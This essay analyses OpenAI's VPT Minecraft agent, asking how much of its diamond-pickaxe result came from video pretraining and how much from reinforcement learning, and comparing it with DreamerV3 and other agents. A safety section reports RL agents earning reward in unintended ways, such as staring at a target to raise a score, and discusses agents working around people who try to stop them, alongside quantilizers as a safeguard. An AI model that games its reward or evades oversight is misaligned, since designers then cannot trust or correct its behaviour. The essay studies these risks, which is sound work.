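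In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that an agent can become competent at a huge range of tasks by imitating people. But they argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because human data doesn't contain, for example, theorems nobody has discovered. They also think that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out. To keep improving, an agent needs data that improves as it does, and they see its own experience as the only such source. They predict that experience will "become the dominant medium of improvement", on a scale far beyond that of human data.

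Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more, or about 1,000 for every human one, and the system reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. VPT's RL experiment added only about three hours of practice for each hour of video that the foundation model had learned from. An hour of practice and an hour of video may not teach an agent the same amount, but VPT clearly relied much more on human data.

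Silver and Sutton also imagine an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago, which would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world. A model that only imitates has no such test and would keep its teachers' mistakes. In Minecraft, such a model would copy a wasteful way of searching for diamonds if most players on YouTube searched that way.

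The history of Go is the best support for this view. AlphaGo began by copying human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and learned only by playing itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on professional games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played much worse. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, found new strategies in both games and changed how people play them.

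If Minecraft is like Go, better RL will make human video unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero shows that RL can surpass human data once it has rewards to learn from. The comparison is weak, though, because VPT needed human video to reach a first reward, while even random players win some games in Go self-play, so AlphaGo Zero had rewards from the start.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that RL's successes came in simulators with a single, precise reward, and that the abilities of agents trained this way did not carry over to open-ended problems. Human data provided the missing breadth, and the field largely set experience-based RL aside in its favour. They think researchers lost something in this shift, partly because strong priors from human data reduced the need for agents to explore. The VPT team deliberately relied on such a prior when it replaced the usual bonus for random behaviour with the KL penalty,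 though it weakened the penalty as training went on.

Silver made a similar point at the 12th Heidelberg Laureate Forum. According to Physics World, he said that giving an AI the knowledge people already have does not explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton's objection also concerns goals. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he described learning and having a goal as central parts of the mind. In September 2025 he also discussed whether language models are a dead end with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A few weeks later, in *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with one of OpenAI's founding members, Patel restated Sutton's case in its most persuasive form, arguing that animals have to make sense of the world without labels or language, so perhaps an AI should be able to look at a computer screen and work out what is going on from scratch.

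By that standard, VPT's foundation model is the wrong starting point. It learned what people do in a situation but not what they are trying to achieve, and it could not tell whether an action had worked. RL gave it a goal and a way to judge its actions, but only for the one task the team had broken down into rewarded items. Someone who agrees with Sutton could therefore accept every result in the VPT paper and still regard pretraining as a detour.

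### A prior from pretraining and a goal from reward

The 2022 MineDojo paper described how pretraining could fit into agent research without replacing RL. Fan and colleagues sorted recent work into four groups by what large-scale pretraining contributed to the agent.

| What the work contributes | An example from Fan and colleagues | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decision Transformer | Uses the kind of network behind language models to choose actions |
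| Representations | R3M | Trains a robot's vision on first-person video of human activities |
| Policies | AlphaStar, VPT | Starts the agent with behaviour copied from people |
| Rewards | DVD, a model that judges behaviour from video | Tells the agent how well it is doing |

MineCLIP provides a reward, and the MineDojo agent also uses its encoder to process images. Fan and colleagues call VPT "complementary" to their approach and suggest using MineCLIP's reward to fine-tune a VPT policy on tasks described in words. One set of internet videos would then provide both the agent's skills and the reward that RL uses to fine-tune them. The paper does not test this combination.

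Shunyu Yao, who helped develop several early language-model agents, gave a more general version of the argument in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and the priors an agent brings to it. Researchers focused on algorithms for decades. OpenAI then focused on environments, with projects such as Universe, which tried to turn ordinary software into something an agent could practise on. This approach worked for Dota 2 but came nowhere near solving web navigation, and an agent trained in one domain did not transfer to another. According to Yao, it became clear only after GPT-2 or GPT-3 that "the missing piece is priors", and that researchers could get them in a way unrelated to RL.

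Yao had run into the problem in 2019, when he fine-tuned GPT-2 to play text adventure games. The agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help it in the next one. He argues that people manage new games better because they can think before they act, for example by working out that a dungeon is dangerous and that they should look for a weapon.

Yao's solution was to let agents reason in words, treating each thought as another kind of action. He argues that this works because the model has already learned from language pretraining which thoughts tend to be useful. Without that knowledge, adding thoughts would make exploration harder. An agent choosing at random between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million, can expect $500,000, but its expected winnings fall toward zero as more empty boxes are added. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, because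 there is no limit to their number and none changes the world directly. VPT's behavioural prior guides key presses in the same way that language pretraining guides thoughts. A random policy spreads its probability across 8,641 button combinations, while a pretrained one puts most of its probability on the few that make sense.

Yao and Baker's VPT team disagree about where the prior should come from. Yao writes that language pretraining created good priors for conversation but less useful ones for video games and controlling computers, which are further from internet text. Baker's team took their prior from recordings of Minecraft play. This avoided that problem in Minecraft, but the resulting model only works in Minecraft and can't reason in words about what to do next.

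Andrej Karpathy reached a similar position from inside OpenAI. In October 2025 he told Patel that the early effort to train agents on games, which OpenAI had joined, was "a bit of a misstep". He had doubted that games would lead to general AI, and wanted something that could do the work of an accountant. His own project trained an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He said it was far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward. Today's computer-using agents start from a large language model, and he thinks the language model has to come first. In 2017 Karpathy co-wrote *World of Bits*, which introduced a platform for web agents, with Linxi Fan, who later led MineDojo. Baker and colleagues cite it when they list computer tasks that are hard to learn with RL.

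Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that lets a zebra run within minutes of its birth. He distinguishes the knowledge a model gains from pretraining from the more general abilities it gains, such as learning from examples in its prompt. He thinks the knowledge may hold agents back, since they rely on it and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. This is close to Silver and Sutton's worry about a ceiling, but Karpathy would deal with it by improving pretrained models.

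Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that researchers had tried to build agents too soon. He added that capabilities tend to arrive quickly once the groundwork exists, and that focused effort can achieve a lot before then, even if it eventually stalls. I think this describes the MineRL competitions before VPT fairly well.

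Patel defended combining the methods after his interview with Sutton. Human data may run out, as fossil fuels will, but he argued that using it has not led AI to a dead end. He also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token (a word or part of a word) long. In VPT, an episode would be one frame, or a twentieth of a second.

The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the player in the recording took the action a*. Behavioural cloning changes the policy in the direction ∇ log π(a*), which makes a* more likely. Now suppose the policy instead tries an action of its own and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the player's. Its expected reward is π(a*), the probability that it chooses a*, and RL changes the policy in the direction

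∇π(a*) = π(a*) · ∇ log π(a*).

Both updates point the same way, but the RL update is multiplied by π(a*), the probability that the policy chooses the right action. If the policy already chooses it half the time, the RL update is half as strong as the one from behavioural cloning. If the policy chooses evenly among VPT's 8,641 combinations, the RL update is 8,641 times weaker on average, because the policy almost never tries the right combination. Imitation avoids this exploration problem because the recording shows the right action.

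However, the equivalence holds for only one frame at a time. A policy trained this way is rewarded only for matching the player's current action, whereas the RL agent in Minecraft had to connect its actions to rewards that might come thousands of frames later. Imitation and RL may be "continuous", as Patel put it, but lengthening the episode from one frame to 12,000 introduces planning, delayed rewards and the possibility of finding a method no player has used.

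Reasoning models fit the same pattern. According to *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models, RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with the pretrained models available from about 2024.

The idea that the routes merged describes current practice well, but it is the hardest of the four readings to disprove, because it would hold whether pretraining contributed 95% and RL 5%, or the reverse. It can't guide the design of the next system without an account of what kind of prior RL needs and how good that prior must be, and Yao, Karpathy and the VPT team give different answers to those questions.

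### An old method with a new source of data

One reading is that little changed, and most of the support for it is in the VPT paper itself. Baker and colleagues cite AlphaGo and AlphaStar as earlier systems that imitated labelled human games. The KL penalty came from AlphaStar, the RL algorithm from an earlier OpenAI paper, and the idea of labelling demonstrations with an inverse dynamics model from Torabi and colleagues. The paper also cites a much older example of imitation, ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that learned to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver. Even in Minecraft, a team in the 2019 MineRL competition had already pretrained a model on human actions and refined it with RL.

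MineDojo's classification also supports this view, since it groups VPT with AlphaStar. An online commenter listed VPT's stages, from filtering the videos to fine-tuning with RL, and described the fine-tuning as mostly standard. The commenter was impressed by how many stages the team had built on one another.

Baker and colleagues make a narrower claim, that they were the first to get promising results from this kind of imitation learning on extremely large, noisy and free video datasets. By that account, the main advance is the source and scale of the data, along with the demanding interface.

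How much that change matters depends on whether inverse dynamics models can label other kinds of video. AlphaGo's method suited only the few domains with archives of recorded moves. If the labelling works outside Minecraft, far more tasks could use the same method. If it works well only in Minecraft, VPT has added just one more suitable domain, with a simulator that takes little compute and millions of fans who post videos.

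The precedent also gives a reason to doubt that pretraining is necessary. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, so if VPT is Minecraft's AlphaGo, one would expect a later system to learn Minecraft without video.

### A policy that acts without a goal

Which of these accounts is right also matters for AI safety. Some people distinguish tool AI, which answers questions or makes predictions for people to act on, from agent AI, which chooses actions itself to achieve a goal. A self-supervised language model looks like a tool because it continues text when prompted and its training never rewarded it for changing anything in the world. An RL system looks like an agent, and it may find ways to earn reward that its designers did not intend. This raises the hope that general AI built by scaling self-supervised models would be a powerful tool, with people still making the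 decisions.

VPT complicates this hope because its pretraining alone produced a model that acts. The foundation model chooses 20 actions a second, hunts animals and fights zombies, although it has never received a reward. Its training was not purely self-supervised, since the action labels came from a model that had learned from paid players. But it was the same kind of prediction task as GPT-3's training, with key presses in place of words, and the model plays when its output is connected to the game.

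| System | Learned by | What it does | What shapes its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Predicting the next word | Writes text when prompted | What people tend to write |
| VPT foundation model | Predicting players' actions | Plays continuously | What players tend to do |
| VPT after RL | Reward for each item | Works towards a diamond pickaxe | The reward, limited by the KL penalty |
| MineCLIP | Matching clips with words | Scores a clip against a sentence | Which words go with which scenes |

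One defense of the hope is that the foundation model acts but does not pursue anything. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". The online comment that listed VPT's stages described the foundation model as doing whatever it guesses a person would do, "in an undirected shortsighted way". The model rarely makes crafting tables, which fits that description. A system like this may cause accidents, but it's unlikely to work around people who try to stop it, because its training didn't reward one outcome over another.

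The reply is weaker than it seems, because RL is not the only thing that can make a predictor agent-like. People have goals, so a model that copies them also copies stretches of goal-directed behaviour. The foundation model sometimes makes a crafting table, which takes nearly 1,000 actions in a sensible order. Fine-tuning can also steer the model toward a particular behaviour without any reward. After the team fine-tuned it on the house-building recordings, it sometimes began to build rudimentary shelters.

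Pretraining also makes reward-driven agents easier to build. In VPT, reinforcement learning made progress only when it started from a pretrained policy, so better self-supervised models may lead to more capable agents instead of replacing them. OpenAI released the weights of its models, so anyone could train them further with a reward. MineCLIP looks the most like a tool of the four, but RL agents were trained to maximize its score, and some learned to do so by staring at the target.

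A useful distinction remains in what selects the actions. A policy trained to imitate stays roughly within the range of human behaviour, whereas one trained on a reward can leave it. An online commenter on VPT asked whether the foundation model could be used for experiments on quantilizers, which try to get some of the benefits of pursuing a goal while staying within that range. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of behaviour that people consider reasonably safe, ranks the possible courses of action by how well they serve a goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution instead of taking the best.

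This gives a guarantee about harm. If the base distribution gives a course of action a the probability γ(a), the quantilizer gives it at most γ(a)/q. For any measure of harm c that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore limited:

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c].

If a human-like player destroys someone else's house in one episode out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so in at most one episode out of 100, no matter how the designers defined the goal. A system that maximised a badly chosen goal might do it in every episode.

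VPT is an attractive base for a quantilizer because it approximates how people play an open-ended game, and earlier work had few such models to experiment with. But a quantilizer is meant to limit how much more likely any behaviour becomes than under the base model, and that limit has to hold over whole stretches of play. A quantilizer that picked from the better half of the distribution at every frame could make a sequence up to 2^60 times as likely over the 60 frames it takes to get a log, so the limit would be too loose to be useful. Choosing among whole episodes keeps the limit meaningful but restricts what the agent can achieve. In 2,500 hour-long episodes, the foundation model never got past the crafting table, so a quantilizer that took the best of them would not have made even a wooden pickaxe. Fine-tuned models would be a better base, but the trade-off between reaching further and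 staying close to human behaviour would remain.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the imitation. Baker and colleagues warn that models pretrained on internet data can copy inappropriate behaviour, and a model may do things in unfamiliar situations that no player would. A quantilizer limits how much more often those things happen than under the base model, so it can't make a base model safe if that model already does them too often.

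VPT's KL penalty also ties the agent to human behaviour, but it does not offer the same protection. It mainly penalises the agent for no longer doing things that people do. If the pretrained policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and RL raises that to half the time, the KL term is only about 0.69, even before the weight on it shrinks. A quantilizer with q = 1% would allow the same action at most once in 100 times. The team did not design the penalty as a safety measure.

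Silver and Sutton want AI to rely much more on experience, but they accept that this would bring risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and moving away from human data may make them harder to understand. Silver and Sutton also see some advantages. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is causing concern and change it, and people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Learning from the physical world would also take time, since even an AI has to wait for a drug trial to finish. Their safeguards depend on the agent responding to people's concerns, while a quantilizer keeps the agent near behaviour that people have already shown.

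### The facts on which the readings part

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement, most directly by testing whether an agent can obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human video. The case for pretraining depends on this being impossible or requiring far more resources. Success without video would greatly strengthen Silver and Sutton's case and the comparison with AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. VPT's failed run from random weights doesn't settle the question, which DeepMind later studied with its Dreamer agents.

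A related question is what RL added to the pretrained policy. OpenAI described RL as "eliciting" performance, and its researchers suspected that the model already had skills it had not yet shown. If most of the skills were already there, RL mainly chose among them and pretraining deserves most of the credit. If RL created abilities that the videos did not contain, or agents went well beyond the players they had copied, human data would look more like a starting point. The agent made iron pickaxes at a higher rate than the contractors did, but this is weak evidence for the second possibility, because repeated practice on one task would raise the rate even if the agent used only human methods.

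If pretraining supplies the prior and reward supplies the goal, the reward still has to come from somewhere. People who knew the technology tree designed VPT's reward, and MineCLIP's was unreliable. If internet data can also supply goals, pretraining takes over part of the job that this reading gives to RL. Otherwise, someone must specify what counts as success for every new task, and combining pretraining with RL will work best where success is easy to specify, as in mathematics or games.

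Finally, the view that little changed depends on how well VPT's method works outside Minecraft. AlphaGo's recipe needed recorded moves, and VPT's only new ingredient was a way to train on video that lacks them. That ingredient mattered a great deal if video labelled this way has since produced capable agents for ordinary computer work or robots. If the successful agents in those fields started from language models instead, VPT looks more like a clever solution to the shortage of data in one game.

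## Which stage of Video PreTraining did the work

The agent that made a diamond pickaxe went through four stages of training: the IDM, the foundation model, the early-game fine-tuning and RL. People who think pretraining is the better route to general AI can credit the foundation model, while those who agree with Silver and Sutton can credit RL. Baker and colleagues published the resources each stage used and the results of leaving some stages out. These figures answer part of the question, but several experiments that the team did not run could answer more of it.

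### What each stage cost

The table covers the training that led to the diamond pickaxe. GPUs are graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and CPUs are general-purpose processors. A GPU-day is one GPU running for a day.

| Stage | Computing | GPU-days | Play it learned from | Payments to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics model | 32 A100 GPUs for 4 days | 128 | 1,962 hours recorded by contractors | About $40,000 |
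| Foundation model (0.5 billion parameters) | 720 V100 GPUs for about 9 days | 6,480 | About 70,000 hours of web video | About $320, for sorting frames |
| Early-game fine-tuning | 16 A100 GPUs for about 2 days | 32 | About 3,000 of the same 70,000 hours | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for about 6 days | 480 | About 233,000 hours of the agent's own play | None |

Pretraining the foundation model took 91% of these GPU-days, but that figure is for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the agent that made diamond pickaxes used the 248-million-parameter version. Baker and colleagues do not report the compute used for the smaller model. It has half as many parameters and went through the video 15 times instead of 30, so a rough guess is a quarter of the compute, or 1,620 GPU-days. Pretraining's share would then fall to 72%.

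The GPUs were also not all the same type. The A100 is newer and faster than the V100, and the team does not name the type it used for RL. If the RL GPUs were also A100s, and one A100 is as fast as three V100s, pretraining's share falls to 46% and RL's rises to 41%.

This still leaves out the CPUs, which mostly ran copies of Minecraft for the agent to practise in. Together they produced about 32,000 frames a second, the same rate as 1,600 people playing at normal speed. If renting one GPU costs as much as renting 60 CPUs, the CPUs add the equivalent of 5,700 GPU-days, and RL becomes nearly as expensive as the full-size foundation model. Only the IDM's place in the ranking is clear, because Baker and colleagues call its share of the computing negligible in the NeurIPS version of the paper.

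The amount of experience is easier to work out. In RL the agent played about 1.4 million episodes of 12,000 frames each, or 16.8 billion frames. At 20 frames a second, this comes to

16.8 × 10⁹ / (20 × 3,600) ≈ 233,000 hours.

That is almost 27 years of continuous play, and more than three times the 70,000 hours of video. These totals come from the VPT paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly lower ones, about 1.3 million episodes and 14 billion frames, but that many frames would still be 194,000 hours, or 2.8 times the video. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also puts the total at about 230,000 hours.

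However, hours are a poor unit for comparing the two. Each hour of video gave the policy up to 72,000 examples of what a player did. An hour of practice, or six episodes, contained about 550 rewarded items if the agent collected everything on the team's list, and usually far fewer. The smaller model also went through the video 15 times, while RL used each piece of play at most once to improve the agent's choice of actions. Counting those repeats, pretraining supplied about a million hours of training material, four times as much as RL.

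Contractors earned $20 an hour, so the 2,000 hours of recordings used to train the IDM cost about $40,000. The team thinks $2,000 worth might have been enough. All the recordings behind the paper's results came to about 4,500 hours and $90,000, including some used only to measure how well people play. OpenAI spent about $160,000 on contractors over the whole project, partly on recordings that it lost to software bugs or made for ideas it dropped. The Decoder put the cost of the 2,000 labelled hours at just under $2,000, about a twentieth of the actual figure, while PC Gamer's *How do you train an AI to play Minecraft?* put it at $160,000, four times the actual figure.

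Recording 70,000 hours at the same rate would have cost $1.4 million. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than the contractors, since all nine worked on the project full time for over six months.

### What happened without each stage

The team's ablations, training runs that leave out one part of a method, show that the agent needed both a behavioural prior and RL in this setup. It could not reliably collect logs without the prior, and it got no further than stone tools without RL.

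Later agents show that neither requirement holds for Minecraft in general. The agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found diamonds by RL without human data, though with simpler controls than VPT's. Ryu and colleagues built an agent called Mirror, in which a video model generates the next frames of skilled play and an IDM works out which keys would produce them. One version found diamonds without any reward in seven of 128 hour-long episodes (5.5%), which is a small sample. A hand-written program set the next item for the video model to get, so people still provided the goals.

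RL can also take abilities away. *GROOT*, a paper on a later Minecraft agent, tested the released VPT models on a wider set of tasks and found that the RL-trained model had lost most of its abilities outside the path to diamonds. The early-game model did better overall. So although RL looks indispensable for the diamond task, someone who cares about general ability could reasonably prefer the model before RL.

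### Why neither stage has a share of the result

The ablations cannot show how much of the result came from pretraining and how much from RL. The agent found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes with both, and in none with only one of them. Adding either stage to the other therefore produces the whole gain, so each would seem to deserve all the credit.

Game theorists have a rule for dividing credit in such cases, called the Shapley value. It averages what an ingredient adds over every order in which the ingredients could arrive. If v is the diamond rate in percent, RL's credit is

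½ · [v(RL alone) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(pretraining alone)] = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (20 − 0) = 10.

Pretraining also gets 10, so each receives half. But any two indispensable ingredients would get half each, whatever they do, so this tells us nothing specific about VPT. The split also depends on how we count the ingredients. Without the KL penalty the agent never got past crafting tables, so the penalty could count as a third ingredient, which would cut RL's share to a third. Also counting the foundation model and the early-game fine-tuning separately would cut it to a quarter, although the training is the same.

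Comparing the stages by gain per unit of computing doesn't help much either. The early-game fine-tuning took only 32 GPU-days and used video the model had already been trained on, yet it raised the average reward after RL from about 13 to about 25. That is the largest gain per GPU-day in the project, but it would be odd to conclude that this stage mattered more than the training before it.

It makes more sense to ask what job each stage does, and Ryu and colleagues tested one of these jobs separately. They had VPT's RL-trained agent play ahead in a copy of the game, and showed a new agent the resulting pictures but not the key presses. The new agent started from random weights, learned which keys would produce those pictures, and obtained its first diamonds after about 80 hours of play. Learning what the keys do is therefore quick when something else decides what should happen next. This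 fits the low cost of VPT's IDM, which had the same job, and suggests that the 70,000 hours of video and 233,000 hours of practice went mainly into learning what to do.

RL can also have a narrower role than it had in VPT. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that learns facts about the game, then imitates people, and only then trains with RL. After imitation, the agent was still unreliable in menus, where a small cursor error can ruin a craft, and RL was meant to fix this. A fixed reference policy keeps the agent from drifting too far, much as the KL penalty did in VPT. The stages are in the same order as OpenAI's, but RL mostly makes this agent's existing skills more reliable, whereas VPT's agent also had to discover new behaviour during RL, such as how to smelt iron.

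### The experiments that are missing

The most useful missing experiment is RL starting from a policy trained only on contractor play. Baker and colleagues trained policies on up to 1,000 hours of this play, but tested them only before RL. Their from-scratch run used no human data, so it shows that RL needed some imitation first, but not that it needed internet video. A fair test would train a policy to imitate the 1,962 hours of contractor recordings directly, then apply the same reward, KL penalty and amount of RL as in the main run.

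If that agent also reached diamonds, the web video would seem helpful but unnecessary. This would support the view that VPT mainly repeated AlphaGo's recipe, and Silver and Sutton could argue that people only need to get an agent as far as its first rewards. If the agent never got past wood and stone, the case for internet-scale pretraining would be much stronger.

The closest later evidence comes from Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned from about 2,500 hours of contractor play and no web video of Minecraft, then trained by RL inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of its actions. According to Ryu and colleagues, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Contractor data can therefore be enough to reach a diamond occasionally. But Dreamer 4 never trained by RL in the real game, so we can't tell from this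 result how well such a policy would do after 233,000 hours there. Mirror's 5.5% also came from contractor recordings, but its video model had already learned from general web video. That may have helped, although the two agents differ in too many other ways to be sure.

An easier experiment would start RL from a policy trained only on the 3,000 hours of early-game video. The team already had such policies from its tests of the IDM's labels, and the best of them got as far as the early-game model did before RL. If RL taught one of them to get diamonds, the other 67,000 hours would have contributed little to this task. Running RL from policies trained on different amounts of video would also show how much practice an hour of video saves. People who think pretraining and RL have merged need that number to decide how to divide resources between them.

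Repeated runs would also help. The overall ranking of the four RL runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but how far each one got could be. Of the two pretrained runs with a KL penalty, only the one from the early-game model learned to smelt iron, and discoveries like this may depend on a few lucky episodes. If each starting policy had an even chance of discovering smelting, one run of each would produce this pattern a quarter of the time. With three runs of each, the chance that all three early-game runs succeeded and all three others failed would be one in 64.

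The early-game model also showed signs of smelting iron in the team's preliminary comparison, so its success was probably not a fluke. The foundation model had only one attempt. If more attempts showed that it sometimes learned to smelt, early-game fine-tuning would look like a way to reduce the practice needed rather than a necessary stage, and broad pretraining would account for more of the result.

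Baker and colleagues also never tested how much their agent depended on the list of rewarded items. Rewarding only the diamond pickaxe would almost certainly fail, because under the team's discount factor 8 points at the end of an episode are worth only about 0.00005 at the start. Removing rewards gradually, starting with planks and sticks, would be more informative. If the agent still reached iron, its prior must have carried it through the unrewarded steps, which would favour pretraining. If it stalled, much of the credit would belong to the people who wrote the list rather than to either route.

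The VPT team could check what RL added, without any new training, by searching its videos for the agent's more advanced techniques, such as its digging patterns and its habit of burning old wooden pickaxes as fuel. If players in the videos already did these things, RL mainly selected and practised human methods. Techniques that appear nowhere in the footage would be the first good evidence that the agent had gone beyond the people it copied. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver on a similar comparison, of AlphaGo Zero's corner openings with those of human players. Over 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the patterns that humans use and then dropped some of them for its own, so DeepMind could see which ideas came from RL.

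## Whether human video is needed: Dreamer in Minecraft

Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft without copying anyone, which greatly weakens the case for human video. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. They designed it as a general RL algorithm and ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, so they did not tune it specially for Minecraft.

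### Practising inside a predicted game

DreamerV3 learns a world model of the game and does its trial and error inside that model's predictions. Two other networks work with it: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which is a value function like the one in VPT's RL stage. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describes a loop with these steps:

1. The agent plays 64 copies of Minecraft at once and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received. The store holds 5 million steps.
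2. The world model trains on 64-step stretches from the store. It compresses each picture, along with the inventory, into a short code. From the earlier codes and the agent's last action, it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. The actor practises without the game. Starting from a stored moment, it chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code, and the actor chooses again. This goes on for 15 steps, or three quarters of a second of play.
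4. The critic estimates the reward that would follow the end of the stretch. Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.
5. The improved actor returns to the real game, and the new recordings correct the world model where its predictions were wrong.

Fifteen steps are far too few to find a diamond, so the critic has to bring information about distant rewards back to the present. The target for each imagined moment t is

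R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · [(1 − λ) · v_t + λ · R_(t+1)],

where r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The discount factor γ is 0.997, and λ, which is 0.95, sets how far the target relies on the later steps of the stretch instead of the critic's immediate estimate. At the last step the target is simply the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic expects 2 points at the start of a stretch, and the agent earns nothing but ends up facing iron ore, where the critic expects 3. After discounting, the 3 points are worth about 2.9 at the start, so the actions that led to the ore become more likely although none of them earned a reward.

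Practicing inside the model also lets the agent learn more from each hour of play. DreamerV3 trains on each real step about 32 times. If it imagines 15 steps ahead each time, the actor gets roughly 480 imagined steps for every real one.

DreamerV3 explores with an entropy bonus, a reward for random behaviour, which did not help VPT's agent when it started from random weights. To keep the bonus from being too strong in some tasks and too weak in others, DreamerV3 divides the targets by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent targets, but only when that gap is larger than 1. This scales large rewards down to a standard size but leaves small or rare ones small, so the bonus outweighs them and an agent that has found almost no reward keeps trying different things.

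### Every run found a diamond, but few episodes did

The team trained ten agents with different random seeds for 100 million steps each. At 20 steps a second, this is about 1,400 hours, or 58 days, of play per agent. The preprint gives about 100 days, which seems to be a mistake. Each run took 8.9 days on one A100 GPU.

All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes, or about one in 250. The "100%" in the paper's results is the share of runs that ever found a diamond, which readers can easily mistake for the success rate per episode. A news report reprinted in Scientific American (2025) gives Danijar Hafner's estimate that the agent needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for expert players. The nine days are probably GPU running time, during which the agent plays 64 games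 in parallel.

The researchers gave three established RL algorithms the same task and number of steps. A perfect episode earns 12 points, one for each item on the way to a diamond.

| Algorithm | Average score after 100 million steps | Runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | 100% |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | 0% |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | 0% |
| PPO | 5.1 | 0% |

Some of these baselines got as far as an iron pickaxe. The team tuned the learning rate and entropy bonus of IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft but did not tune DreamerV3 for it, so the comparison is reasonably fair to the baselines. It shows that the choice of RL algorithm matters even when every agent has the same controls and rewards. VPT's algorithm is related to PPO, which was the weakest of the four algorithms here.

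The preprint compares DreamerV3's one GPU for nine days with VPT's 720 GPUs for nine days, but OpenAI used those 720 GPUs for pretraining, not RL. DreamerV3 still used less than 2% as many GPU-days as VPT's RL stage.

### Two versions of the same task

DreamerV3 and VPT's agent did not play under the same rules.

| | DreamerV3 | VPT's RL-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A 64 × 64 picture, plus its inventory, held item, health, hunger and breath as numbers | A 128 × 128 picture |
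| Crafting | One action, no menu | Mouse and on-screen menus |
| Breaking blocks | Accelerated | Normal speed, with the attack button held down |
| Episode | Up to 30 minutes, ending at death | 10 minutes, continuing after death |
| Reward | 1 point for the first of each of 12 items | Up to 40 points for 15 kinds of item, often for several of each |
| Goal | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
| Human play in training | None | About 70,000 hours of web video and 1,962 hours from contractors |
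| The agent's own play | About 1,400 hours | About 233,000 hours |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | Almost 20% |

The controls matter most. If breaking a log took five attack actions in a row instead of 60, a policy that presses attack half the time would succeed about once in 32 attempts, and RL would have successes to reinforce. Similarly, a random policy has almost no chance of opening a menu and dragging planks into the right squares, but it will eventually pick a "craft planks" action if the controls include one.

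DreamerV3 also received information that VPT's agent had to read off the screen. One of its inputs lists the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode, which directly indicates which rewards it has already collected. The team also fixed some quirks of the MineRL software. For instance, the original task ended as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond and receive the reward.

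DreamerV3 does not directly refute Baker and colleagues' claim that RL from scratch fails, because their claim was about the native human interface. They contrasted their work with earlier Minecraft research that had relied on shortcuts for crafting and attacking, and DreamerV3 used both kinds of shortcut. Its designers changed block breaking, following OpenAI's 2021 curriculum study, because a policy that chooses actions at random would struggle to keep a key pressed for long. That reason supports Baker and colleagues' claim.

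DreamerV3 refutes a broader claim that many readers took from VPT, that an agent cannot get a diamond in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a curriculum. It got diamonds without either, though it had easier controls and a list of rewards. The result also weakens VPT's from-scratch run as evidence, since that run used only one algorithm and DreamerV3 shows that a better one can go further. Nobody has reported how DreamerV3 performs with a mouse, a keyboard and normal block breaking.

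DreamerV3 is only partly comparable to AlphaGo Zero, which beat the version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games. DreamerV3 found diamonds about 50 times less often than VPT's agent, despite easier controls and episodes three times as long. But it had practised for less than 1% as many hours, and its success rates were still rising when training stopped, so we don't know how well it would have done if it had continued.

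### Are milestone rewards human guidance?

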